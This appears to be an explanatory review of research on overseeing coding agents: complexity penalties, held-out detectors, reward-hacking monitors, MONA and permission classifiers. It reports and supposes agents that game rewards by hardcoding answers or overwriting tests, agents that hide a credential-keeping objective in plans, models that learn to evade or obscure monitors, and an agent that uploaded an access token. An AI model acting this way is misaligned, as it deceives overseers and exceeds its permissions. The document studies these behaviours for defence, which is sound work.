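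A stricter option for code is to replace the language-model verifier with a formal one, a program that checks a mathematical proof that the code meets its specification. An agent can't persuade such a verifier with clear writing, but it may be able to change what it has to prove. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) describes three ways to do this:

- Weaken the promise about the result. The date parser's specification could change from "returns the correct date" to "returns a date".
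- Restrict the inputs. The specification could cover only dates with four-digit years.
- Add an assumption that the verifier accepts without proof, such as that the failing case never occurs.

The method's developers therefore run a separate audit for such changes, whose result can override the verifier's. A formal proof also covers only what the specification mentions, so a proof that the date parser works would not cover the nightly job.

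### What is missing for agent plans

None of these experiments trained an agent to write long plans that people could check more easily. The results on human checking come from grade-school math, where a solution takes a few lines and has one correct answer. Agent plans are much longer. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to verify agents, estimates that current methods can handle plans of 5 to 30 actions in limited settings, but not plans of 50 to more than 500 actions in open-ended work such as software engineering.

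Length may be an easier problem to solve than the lack of correct answers to train on. Kirchner and colleagues could reward the helpful prover for being right because they knew the answer to every problem. Tests can show whether the date parser repair works, but not whether the agent added the nightly job to help the team or to keep its access.

A developer could create such examples by telling an agent in the sneaky role to hide a credential in a plan that otherwise looks normal. The verifier would then train on plans with known hidden objectives, and the helpful agent would learn to justify new permissions in a way that the sneaky agent couldn't imitate. For instance, the helpful agent might request a token that can only read the code and expires the next morning, which wouldn't give a sneaky agent the lasting access it wanted.

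## How much capability does a complexity penalty cost?

A complexity penalty can make an agent worse at its job, much as legibility training can. If the agent drops only steps it never needed, its performance doesn't suffer. Otherwise, the loss depends largely on how strong the penalty is and how hard the task is.

### Reward minus description length

Stefansson and Johansson (2021), in *Computing Complexity-aware Plans Using Kolmogorov Complexity*, express this trade-off for a planner that chooses a sequence of actions. The planner maximizes

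total reward − β · K(actions)

K is the description length of the sequence, measured by its Kolmogorov complexity (the length of the shortest program that outputs it). β is the weight of the penalty, like λ in the overseer's formula. (It is unrelated to the β that measures an agent's efficiency in goal inference.)

Description length differs from the number of steps. "Go right 59 times, then down 59 times" describes 118 steps, but a dozen unrelated moves may take more words to describe.

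Nobody can compute K exactly for every sequence. To prove that a program is the shortest, we would have to rule out every shorter one, and no general method can tell whether a program that is still running will ever finish. The length of any program that produces the sequence is only an upper limit on K. Stefansson and Johansson therefore estimate K by cutting the sequence into blocks of 12 actions. For each distinct block, they add its estimated complexity and the logarithm of the number of times it occurs, so repeating a block adds little. This estimate can miss patterns that span the whole sequence. In one room, it gave a route along two walls a complexity of 92 and a zigzag route about 36, though a person could describe either in a few words.

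In a hypothetical example, an agent has to correct how ten files read dates. Eight files need the same edit and two need special treatment. Each plan has ten edits, so counting steps can't distinguish them.

| Plan | Reward | K | Score at β = 0.002 | Score at β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A differently worded edit in every file | 1.0 | 60 | 0.88 | −0.20 |
| The same edit in eight files and special edits in two | 1.0 | 40 | 0.92 | 0.20 |
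| The same edit in all ten, which leaves two files broken | 0.8 | 20 | 0.76 | 0.40 |

At the low β, the penalty only breaks the tie between the two plans that work, but at the high β it is large enough that the top-ranked plan leaves two files broken.

Stefansson and Johansson prove that a penalty does nothing except break ties if

β < d / (largest K − smallest K)

where d is the difference between the best reward and the next-best reward that any plan can earn. In the example, this limit is 0.2/40 = 0.005. (The limit is cautious, since the second plan actually keeps winning until β reaches 0.01.) An overseer will seldom know d. If some other plan earned 0.999 instead of 0.8, d would be 0.001 and the limit would be 200 times lower.

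They also tested a hard limit on the complexity of each 12-move stretch, using a simulated robot in a room of 60 by 60 squares. At its strictest, the limit made the robot repeat a single action throughout each stretch, so it sometimes walked into a wall and had to wait there. When the goal was in the middle of the room, the robot never reached it from some starting points, and from others it kept crossing the goal without stopping. A slightly looser limit let it arrive, but from one starting point it took a detour by way of the wall, which kept each stretch simple but made the whole route more complicated than necessary.

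### How much reasoning can a model lose?

Most experiments on this question penalize the length of a language model's reasoning, not the number of steps in its plans. They are still the best evidence on how much capability models lose when pushed to be brief.

*Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently* (2025) reports that the strongest penalty cut token use on the training problems by up to 50% and left accuracy where it had been before training. Smaller penalties cut token use less but raised accuracy. With the strongest penalty, the model therefore missed the accuracy gain it would otherwise have made from the same training.

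A moderate penalty can also improve accuracy. Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, trained three small models with penalties of different strengths. Accuracy often rose with average response length up to a point, then leveled off or fell. In the clearest case, a model trained with a penalty scored 24.7% on a math competition using about 6,600 tokens per response, while the same model trained without one scored 19.5% using over 12,000. For another model, the version without a penalty did at least as well as the best penalized one.

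The reason seems to be inconsistency. With longer reasoning, a model's most common answer was right more often, but its individual attempts differed from that answer more. A developer who samples many answers and keeps the most common one might therefore want the longer reasoning.

A penalty can also correct a faulty reward. Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains*, found that a model scored by another model learned to pad its answers instead of reasoning. They penalized answers that were much longer than the reasoning before them, without limiting the length of the reasoning itself.

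Li, Duo and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Chain of Thought Compression with One-Domain-to-All Generalization*, tried a more selective penalty. It applied only to problems that the model solved in all eight attempts, and only to responses longer than the median correct one. Accuracy on competition math fell as training went on:

| Reduction in length | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|
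| 18.8% | 0.3 points |
| 28.4% | 1.5 points |
| 34.2% | 2.5 points |
| 37.5% | 2.7 points |

Cutting the first fifth of the text barely reduced accuracy, but further cuts reduced it more. More training for accuracy alone recovered the loss but brought back much of the length. In another model, two rounds of alternating between shortening responses and training for accuracy alone raised accuracy by over a point and left responses only 3% shorter than at the start.

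The penalty also shortened responses in subjects where it had not been applied. In one version of the math-trained model, responses to general-knowledge questions became 33% shorter and scores rose by 1.1 points, while responses to logic puzzles became 22% shorter and scores fell by 1.3 points. Code responses became 32% shorter and scores rose by 3.7 points, because some programs that used to run past the length limit now fit within it. A developer could have achieved some of that gain by raising the limit instead.

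### Hard problems lose the most

Averages can hide a loss on hard problems. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) compares a model with 7 billion parameters with four versions that had further training to reason more briefly. All four scored lower than the original on the two hardest tests. These are the results for one of them, DLER-R1-7B:

| Original score | Score after length training | Change in tokens |
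|---|---|---|
| 39.4 | 35.6 | −77% |
| 52.4 | 49.5 | −75% |
| 89.8 | 91.4 | −65% |
| 92.1 | 93.2 | −59% |

This version gives the clearest contrast because it was the only one of the four to improve on both easier tests. The paper also presents its own training method, which reportedly shortens responses without this loss.

In *To Think or Not to Think* (2026), response length affected accuracy mainly on questions of medium difficulty, which a model answered correctly in more than 25% and at most 75% of its attempts. On those questions, accuracy peaked near the average length of the correct responses and fell when responses were much shorter or longer. This suggests that a length penalty is most likely to reduce accuracy on questions a model gets right only some of the time.

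Some of the capability loss may appear only later. The *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026), on a model from Moonshot AI, says that models trained under rigid token budgets often couldn't make use of a larger budget afterwards and kept cutting their reasoning short on complex problems. Moonshot therefore alternated between training with a budget and training without one, and enforced the budget only on problems the model already solved often enough. This cut output by 25–30% with a negligible effect on performance.

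### How a small penalty can stop learning

Stefansson and Johansson prove that a small enough penalty is harmless if the planner can compare every possible plan. But an agent in training learns only from its own attempts, and even a small penalty can change what it tries.

*Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) describes a task in which an agent had to find a hidden path and fell whenever it stepped off. The researchers added a penalty of 1/128 for each step off the path. This didn't change the best strategy, because a perfect agent never falls. But success dropped to zero for every design they tested, including two that succeeded 55–60% of the time without the penalty. The agents had learned to stay on squares they knew were safe until time ran out. Adding a reward for exploring restored the success of those two designs. The same penalty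 caused no collapse in another task, which had no safe place to wait.

Language models can learn to give up in a similar way. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) describes training with a bonus for short correct answers and a penalty on the length of incorrect ones. Even when the penalty was 30 times weaker than the bonus, training collapsed by step 800, with very short reasoning and lower accuracy.

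The overseer's formula has the same weakness because it penalizes failed attempts too. With the earlier scores for honest work on the date parser (0.80 for a success and −0.40 for a failure) and a probability p of success, the agent's average score is

0.80p − 0.40(1 − p) = 1.2p − 0.4

This is below zero whenever p is less than 1/3. An agent that gives up immediately scores zero, so the penalty rewards it for not attempting hard tasks.

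Developers can avoid this by penalizing only successful runs. *FrogNano* (2026), which studies a small coding agent, gives every failed run a score of zero and lets a successful run use a fixed number of tokens without penalty. Beyond that number, the penalty grows with the logarithm of the run's length.

But selective penalties can still go wrong. In Li and colleagues' experiments, training for too long always led the model to give wrong answers without any reasoning. The full penalty was as large as the reward for a correct answer, and it applied only to problems the model had mastered. Li and colleagues think the model learned to avoid the penalty by failing. They recommend stopping training when accuracy starts to decline.

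### Evidence from agents

The few results on agents' actions are mixed. *ToolSciVer* (2026) trains a model to check scientific claims with tools, such as one that reads charts. Rewarding the model for using tools sparingly cut the average number of calls from 1.05 to 0.74 and raised accuracy by 4 to 5 points, but these tasks are very short.

In *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026), a small penalty on unproductive actions made agents explore more of their games and succeed more often. An agent learns nothing by repeating a failed action, so a penalty on repetition pushes it to try something new. The opposite happened on the hidden path, where an agent could learn only by stepping onto unknown squares.

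*SWE-Shepherd* (2026) used a second model to score a coding agent's possible next steps. The average number of steps fell from 15.2 to 12.2, but the agent solved 51 of 100 tasks instead of 57. The six-task difference could be due to chance, and the method didn't penalize length directly. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) found that training improved an agent's scores and cut its median run on the DeepSWE benchmark from 150 steps to 98. The comparison covers the whole training process, so it can't isolate the effect of any penalty, but it shows that an agent can improve while taking fewer steps.

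The claim that complexity penalties mostly reduce capability is therefore too strong. Mild penalties on successful work have often shortened a model's text by a fifth with little loss of capability, and some have improved accuracy. The claim is more convincing for strong penalties, hard problems and penalties that also apply to failed attempts. There is too little evidence to judge it for agent tasks with hundreds of steps. These studies also measure only whether the agent completed its task, so they miss the loss of work that becomes valuable later.

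### Useful work at risk

A penalty that treats all extra steps alike would discourage at least five kinds of useful work:

| Work | Why it looks unnecessary |
|---|---|
| Tests | The repair works without them |
| Backups | The agent needs them only if something goes wrong |
| Checks | A check that finds no problem doesn't change the result |
| Exploration | Much of what the agent reads turns out to be irrelevant |
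| Error recovery | A run with a corrected mistake is longer than one without a mistake |

A reward can undervalue precautions such as backups. Suppose an agent is about to change a database, and one such change in 100 destroys the data. If losing the data lowers the reward by 1, like any other failure, a backup that prevents the loss is worth 0.01 on average. With a penalty of 0.05 per step, the agent scores higher if it skips the backup. But if losing the data is really 100 times as bad as failing the task, the backup is worth about 1, twenty times its penalty.

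Checks and exploration matter most when the request is unclear. *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (2026) tested an instruction to work efficiently, which is milder than a penalty in training. On well-specified tasks, agents given the instruction still diagnosed the problem and checked their final work. On an ambiguous task, they stopped before reading a file that contained the requirements. Three of five runs failed the hidden tests, compared with none of five without the instruction.

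People can't easily tell from a step count which steps are wasteful either. *RideWay* (2026) collected people's preferences between pairs of agent runs. When two runs differed only in their number of tool calls, the votes split exactly evenly between more calls and fewer. Some extra calls were avoidable, while others checked that a solution was feasible or kept it within the user's constraints.

Training can discourage error recovery because it often rewards or penalizes a run as a whole. *RS-Claw-Evolution* (2026), on agents that analyze satellite and aerial images, explains that if a long successful run scores below its group's average, training discourages all of its steps, including the corrections that made it succeed. The agent can then learn to give up after an error. The paper's training method exempts those corrections from the penalty.

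### Better solutions that look worse

A reference plan is only the simplest plan the overseer knows about. It gives an upper limit on the complexity a task requires, just as a known program gives an upper limit on Kolmogorov complexity. A plan can be as simple as the reference and still contain waste, and a more complex plan may be an improvement.

Suppose the date-parser agent replaces the team's parser with a widely used library. This takes seven steps instead of the reference plan's four, but it fixes the parsing of several date formats that nobody has complained about yet. Both plans pass the tests and receive a reward of 1. After the penalty, the better repair scores 0.85 and the reference plan still scores 1.

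Comparing individual actions is stricter still. *Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification* (2026) scores a shopping agent against the tool calls that a simulator expects it to make:

score = matched calls / (expected calls + penalty for extra calls)

The method allows many extra lookups but no unjustified change to the customer's cart, which leaves room for harmless exploration. But if an agent does in one call what the simulator does in three, it can match at most one of the three calls, so its score can't exceed 1/3 no matter how good the result is.

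Checkers that look only at results can make similar mistakes. In an example from *VerifierBench* (2026), a checker written by the model Qwen3.7 Plus passed its own tests but rejected four of nine valid solutions. The rejected solutions left out a setting that the tool's definition makes optional, and every successful example in the checker's tests had included the setting.

### Removing waste afterwards

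An overseer can also let the agent work freely and then delete what it didn't need. *TRIM* (Mathai, Maniatis and colleagues, 2026) does this with the trajectories of coding agents. In one, an agent changed 21 lines to fix a memory leak in Linux, but only three were necessary. The rest included leftovers from two failed attempts.

TRIM starts from a successful repair and works from large pieces to small ones:

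1. Replay the trajectory, keep the edits that survive in the final code, and group them by the test runs between them.
2. Undo one group at a time, starting with the latest, and run the agent's tests again. If they pass and the patch is shorter, leave that group out.
3. Do the same with all the remaining edits to each file.
4. Do the same with each remaining edit.

The stricter version of TRIM repeats each stage until it can remove nothing more. Mathai and colleagues applied it to four agents' repairs of Linux bugs. They counted a repair as correct if it stopped the crash and a language model judged it equivalent to the developers' fix.

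| Agent | Changed lines removed | Change in the share of bugs repaired correctly |
|---|---|---|
| CrashFixer | 32.9% | +0.9 points |
| OpenHands | 26.6% | −1.1 points |
| Mini-SWE-Agent | 26.0% | −0.4 points |
| SWE-Agent | 17.9% | −0.2 points |

On SWE-bench Verified, TRIM removed 20% of the lines that agents had changed in existing files, and 327 of 330 patches still passed the hidden tests. It left 237 patches unchanged, so the three failures were about 3% of the 93 patches it shortened. The Microsoft team's pruning broke about one patch in nine. Asking an agent to shorten its own patch was less effective than TRIM, and 4–45% of the results, depending on the setup, were invalid or longer than the original.

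Like removal tests generally, TRIM can cut useful work when removing it doesn't cause a failure. It deleted all the documentation in the patches it shortened and about 19% of the changes to tests. An overseer would have to exempt documentation and tests.

The main advantage of trimming is that it doesn't restrict the agent's search for a solution. The agent that fixed the memory leak could make two failed attempts before the third succeeded, and TRIM then removed what the failed attempts left behind. Training with a complexity penalty would have discouraged those attempts. An agent that learned to stop after the first one would have produced a shorter patch but not fixed the leak.

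However, the agent learns nothing from the cleanup. It will probably leave similar waste next time, and the overseer has to do extra test runs, which take about 30 minutes each for the Linux kernel. Trimming also works only on changes that someone can still undo. The team can stop the nightly script from ever running by removing it from the date-parser patch before accepting the patch. But if the script has already used the stored credential to copy the team's code elsewhere, deleting the credential won't remove that copy.

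## Should excess complexity lower the reward or only trigger a review?

Penalizing complexity in training changes the agent, which also changes how much an overseer can learn from a complexity flag. Deleting unneeded steps from a plan, or using complexity only to flag the plan for review, leaves the agent unchanged.

Suppose a complexity flag fires on 70% of plans with a hidden objective and 10% of honest ones. The developer then trains the agent with a penalty for every flagged plan and measures the rates again. (All these numbers are invented.)

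| | Flagged plans among those with a hidden objective | Flagged plans among honest ones | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 70% | 10% | 7 |
| After training | 10% | 5% | 2 |

Before training, a flag raised the odds of a hidden objective sevenfold, but now it only doubles them. The flag also appears on half as many honest plans, partly because honest agents have dropped some waste and perhaps also some useful tests.

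### What happened to the missing cases?

Suppose 100 of every 1,000 plans had a hidden objective before training, and the flag fired on 70 of those and on 90 honest plans, or 160 in all. After training, it fires on 55 plans if every hidden objective remains and on about 51 if nine out of ten are gone, so the overseer again can't tell from the number of flags whether the penalty worked.

The missing flags have three possible explanations. The agent may have stopped trying to keep its access, and now repairs the date parser and leaves. It may still keep its access, but with one step instead of three. Or it may now do the extra work in a form that the complexity measure doesn't count.

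To find out, the overseer has to examine unflagged plans. In a random sample of 200 plans, a careful reviewer would expect to find about 20 hidden objectives if training removed none, and about 2 if it removed nine out of ten. But this assumes that the reviewer can recognize a hidden objective, which is doubtful if the behavior has become harder to see. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga et al., OpenAI, March 2025) reported that strong training against a monitor can leave misbehavior in place but make it less visible.

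### Keeping a detector out of training

*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, a post on the Alignment Forum, makes the case for holding a detector back. In its example, a developer has a list of training methods, and 10% of them produce an aligned model, meaning one with the goals the developer intended. A test passes 90% of aligned models and fails 90% of misaligned ones. The developer saves the test for the end of training, throws away any model that fails, and starts again with another method. The chance that the first model to pass is aligned is

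0.1 × 0.9 / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 50%

If the developer trains against the test instead, the chance is probably still about 10%. In this example, we assume that a misaligned model needs only a small change to pass, so training would mostly make misalignment undetectable rather than remove it. The 50% follows from the assumptions by Bayes' rule, but the 10% is a judgment about how training tends to work.

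Holding the test back is expensive because only 18% of models pass, so the developer would have to train five or six on average to get one that does. It also does little good if the test is weak. If 1% of models are aligned and aligned models are twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a model that passes has only a 2% chance of being aligned. One commenter objected that the methods on the list would probably succeed or fail together, in which case trying another may not help.

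A reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, argues against a strict rule because ordinary training objectives already contain many signals related to alignment, and some signals are more useful in training than held out of it. But how well a developer can measure alignment afterwards depends on which signals it left out of training.

Choosing between plans also leaves the agent unchanged. If the overseer rejects every flagged plan in the invented example before training, 30 plans with a hidden objective and 810 honest ones remain, so the hidden-objective share falls from 10% to 3.6%. Rejecting plans works only if the agent pursues its hidden objective in some plans and not others.

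### Penalties that reduced cheating

Some penalties do work. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HACKTRACE*, trained a model with 8 billion parameters on programming problems, using a prompt that allowed shortcuts such as hardcoding the expected answers. They subtracted λ · ψ from the reward, where ψ is a detector's score for cheating, between 0 and 1. The detector reads the model's internal states while it writes the code. In one series of runs, the results depended heavily on λ:

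| Penalty weight (λ) | Cheating among programs that passed the visible tests | Honest passes among all attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81.6% | 8.2% |
| 0.5 | 81.3% | 9.5% |
| 1 | 29.8% | 23.1% |
| 10 | 2.7% | 27.4% |

A program earns 1 if it passes the visible tests and 0 if it fails. With a penalty weight λ of 0.5, a cheating program that passes and is caught with certainty by the detector still earns 0.5, which is more than an honest program that fails. With a λ of 10, the same cheating program earns −9.

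The choice of detector mattered too. When Jiang and colleagues used a detector based on word frequencies, the model learned to evade it, and cheating returned to 46% of the passing programs in training. But a detector based on structural features of the code kept working for the 240 steps they tested, so not every simple measure fails under training.

These results are encouraging for penalties on cheating, but they don't carry over well to penalties on complexity. Overseers can use a strong penalty when the detector rarely mistakes honest work for cheating. A complexity measure wrongly flags honest agents whenever they write extra tests, so a penalty strong enough to deter the nightly job would also deter the tests.

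### Three ways to use a monitor in training

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) compared different ways of using the same monitor. They trained a small model on programming problems in which it could get full marks by overwriting the tests. They used two monitors, a probe (a small classifier that reads the model's internal states) and a judge (a larger language model that reads its answers). They ran each setup ten times.

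| Use of the monitor | What happens to a suspicious answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Progressive penalty | It loses reward in proportion to the monitor's score | Less hacking, but more risk of evasion |
| Thresholded penalty | It loses a fixed amount if the score is high enough | Most runs still ended in hacking |
| Screening | The developer drops it from training | With the probe, the model did not learn to disguise its internal states, but it still used hacks that the probe missed from the start. With the judge, screening did not help |

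With the progressive penalty at double weight, 40% of runs ended up giving only wrong answers. Light penalties that rarely applied did not reduce hacking at all.

Wong and colleagues found that a monitor's accuracy before training was a poor guide to its usefulness. Their simulated monitors, which made mistakes at random, did as well as or better than real monitors of similar or higher accuracy. A model can't learn to exploit random mistakes, because they have no pattern. But a complexity measure reliably misses short hacks, so a model could learn to exploit that.

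A second monitor kept out of training may not solve the problem. In three of the runs, the accuracy of the judge used in training fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three other judges, which the model had never trained against, fell by 30–34%. An overseer who keeps a monitor in reserve should therefore choose one that uses different evidence, such as the repository's record of how a token was used, instead of another model given the same text.

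Easier problems reduced hacking even without a monitor, from all runs on the hardest set to 60% on the easiest. The researchers then combined easier problems with a more sensitive threshold and either a stronger judge or screening. In a task where the model wrote short biographies and could raise its score by inventing facts, the improved judge cut hacking by about 86 percentage points, while the improved probe cut it by only 9. The design of an intervention can therefore matter a great deal, but a design that works with one monitor may not work with another.

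### Rewarding reasoning that explains the answer

A developer can also reward the model for keeping its reasoning informative. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, based such a reward on mutual information, which measures how much the chain of thought helps to predict the output beyond what the prompt already reveals. For each problem, the model makes 16 attempts. The reward for an attempt depends on

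log P(output, given its own reasoning) − log (average P(output, given the reasoning from each of the 16 attempts))

Suppose an output has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.2 on average. The difference is log 4, or about 1.4. If the reasoning is so generic that any of the other attempts would predict the output equally well, the difference is zero. (The researchers also adjust for the length of the output and cap the reward.)

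They tried this on programming, math, and translating theorems into a formal language. They first rewarded the model for its task score, which it could also earn by hacking, and for satisfying a monitor that read its reasoning. The model learned to hack while writing reasoning that looked honest. Adding the reward for informative reasoning kept the monitor accurate. Hacking then disappeared during training on the programming task, never developed on the math task, and fell but did not disappear on the translation task.

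Anwar and colleagues also told a much larger model how the reward worked and how to exploit it. A judge found deliberate attempts to exploit it in only about 1% of responses, though the model repeated its answer in its reasoning much more often. The experiments on hacking itself used small models. Even informative reasoning may not contain what a monitor needs. If the date-parser agent writes "now store the token", its reasoning predicts the step perfectly but doesn't reveal why the agent is storing the token.

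Leaving the monitor out of training doesn't guarantee clear reasoning either. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) trained models on faulty rewards without a monitor. A monitor that later read the models' reasoning flagged only 18% of the reward hacks on average. Most of the reasoning discussed the task as stated, while the answers followed the faulty reward. Monitorability improved when the training prompts described what the reward actually favored. An overseer who uses complexity only to trigger a review therefore still has to correct faulty rewards.

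### Training the agent one step at a time

Farquhar and six colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a method that needs no detector. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, train the agent to care only about the score of its current step, and leave the long-term judgment to the overseer:

1. The agent takes a step.
2. The overseer predicts how useful the step will be for the rest of the task and gives it an approval score, without seeing what the agent does next.
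3. Training strengthens or weakens the step according to its approval and any immediate reward.
4. Rewards from later steps have no effect on this one.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, later rewards count towards earlier steps, so an agent can learn to prepare a hack well in advance. Suppose the stored credential would let the date-parser agent read the answers to a later task worth 0.5. The overseer sees no need for the credential and gives the step of storing it −0.2, but gives the step of adding the test for 29 February +0.1. Neither step earns an immediate reward.

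| Step | Overseer's approval | Later reward | Total in ordinary training | Total in MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write the test for 29 February | +0.1 | 0 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Store the credential | −0.2 | +0.5 | +0.3 | −0.2 |

Even when the overseer disapproves of storing credentials, ordinary training strengthens the habit, while MONA weakens it whether or not the overseer works out what the credential was for. MONA also rewards the useful test, which a penalty on step count would discourage.

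One of the experiments involved a similar two-step hack. A model wrote tests for a programming problem, then wrote code that was rewarded for passing them. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were correct but so simple that poor code could pass them. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on better tests that the researchers had held back. With MONA, the measured reward was lower, but the code did better on the held-back tests. In both cases the reward for code included a small length penalty, which did not prevent the hack in ordinary training.

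MONA doesn't prevent single-step hacks, such as hardcoding the expected answers. It also requires an overseer who can judge each step well, and steps small enough that no single one can do serious harm. The overseer's approval can't depend on outcomes. When the researchers based it on simulated outcomes in another experiment, a multi-step hack came back.

The method also gives up good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues mention a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts first took for a mistake. They say an agent trained with MONA would probably never learn it. They don't recommend MONA for current systems, for which they suggest trying better monitoring first. They developed it for future agents whose hacks people may be unable to detect.

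### Four designs for the date parser

An overseer facing the nine-step plan today has simpler options. Researchers have tested some of them, though seldom against hidden objectives.

| Design | Effect on the nine-step plan | Has anyone tested it? |
|---|---|---|
| A budget of seven steps | The agent can keep the nightly job by dropping the two new tests | Yes, for cost and success rate |
| A request to justify each extra step | The agent has to explain five steps | Not in this form |
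| Removal of unneeded steps before execution | The two tests may go along with the nightly job | Yes, on household tasks |
| Review of steps that touch something sensitive | A reviewer sees the credential and perhaps the schedule | Yes, on coding agents, with mixed results |

A step budget is the easiest to apply, but it can stop useful work. In *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, Nabi, Alam and colleagues (2026) limited a small model repairing programs to roughly the number of tokens needed for two attempts. The success rate fell from 73.5% to 53.5%, while tokens per successful repair fell by about a factor of twelve. Telling the model its budget did not help, as the model did slightly worse than when given an unrelated sentence of the same length.

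Other results suggest that the harm from a budget depends on the agent and the task. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026), a limit of 60 turns cut off 112 runs, and 108 of them succeeded when the researchers raised the limit to 120. *TestEvo-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Code's success rate at writing tests would fall from 70.6% to 44.2% if every task that cost over $1 counted as a failure. But in *Probe-and-Refine Tuning of Repository Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026), agents without special guidance solved about a quarter of their tasks whether they had 25 steps or 200, and used 2.3 times as many tokens with the larger budget. A budget can therefore save money when extra steps don't help the agent, but it is a weak safeguard because the agent decides which steps to give up.

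If the overseer asks for justifications, the agent can keep the useful tests because they are easy to explain. But it can also justify the credential by saying nightly tests need one, whatever its real goal. Some evidence suggests that explanations can mislead a reviewer. When Wong and colleagues penalized hacks that their judge noticed, the share of hacks with a block of explanation after the code rose from 5% to 29%. The judge was slightly less accurate on these hacks, though the correlation was very weak. Farquhar and colleagues also warn that letting an agent argue for its action before the overseer scores it can make single-step hacks more likely. Self-audits miss much of the unneeded code even when the agent has no reason to lie, but follow-up questions have helped monitors that could also read the agent's reasoning. A justification is most useful if someone checks it with the team,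 as an auditor would check with a bank.

The overseer can instead remove unneeded steps before the agent carries them out, so that the agent never stores the credential. In *Plan Verification for LLM-Based Embodied Task Completion Agents*, Hariharan, Dongre and colleagues (2025) had one language model criticize records of people doing household tasks in a simulator, and another revise them. With Google's Gemini 2.5 in both roles, the system found 89% of the faulty or missing steps, compared with 22% for simple rules, and 99% of its objections were right. The system's mistakes included cutting preparations that a later step needed and treating the second use of a plate as a repetition.

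Household tasks have clearer goals than most software work. *Training the Orchestrator* (2026), on formal planning, describes a tool that simulates a plan and cuts it off as soon as it reaches the goal. If the goal is a working date parser, the tool would cut the plan after the third step, when the agent corrects the faulty line. That would remove the nightly job, but also both new tests and the final check that the repair works.

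Under the last design, the overseer judges each step by what it affects, regardless of how many steps the plan has. Anthropic uses a version of this in Claude Code, its coding agent. In auto mode, a classifier blocks actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment, and the rest run without asking the user. Anthropic says it built this after its own agents took unwanted steps, such as uploading an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. On the date parser, a rule like this would allow the repair and the tests. It might also block the credential, depending on which places the team had marked as trusted.

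Estimates of how well the classifier works vary widely:

- According to Hyrax, which summarizes Anthropic's figures, it blocked 89% of 1,053 dangerous commands, while human testers caught 13.6% of them.
- Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* gives earlier figures from Anthropic, with 17% of overeager actions missed and false alarms on 0.4% of real traffic.
- BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a stress test that varied how clearly users stated their requests. The classifier missed 81% of the actions that went too far and wrongly blocked 19.8% of the others.

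The stress test suggests that the classifier has trouble when the user's wishes are unclear, which is often when excess complexity is also hardest to judge. However, the test covered only 253 actions, and BestHub's account is second-hand.

Review by people has a different weakness, which is that many users seem to approve requests out of habit. They approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Hyrax reports that the testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Users reject 39% of whole plans, though, perhaps because they read a plan more carefully than a long series of requests. So asking the team one question about the credential while they read the plan may work better than interrupting them at every step.

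A review based on access would still miss an agent that hardcodes the answer to the failing date test. The agent edits a file it is supposed to edit, needs no new permission, and takes fewer steps than properly fixing the code would require.
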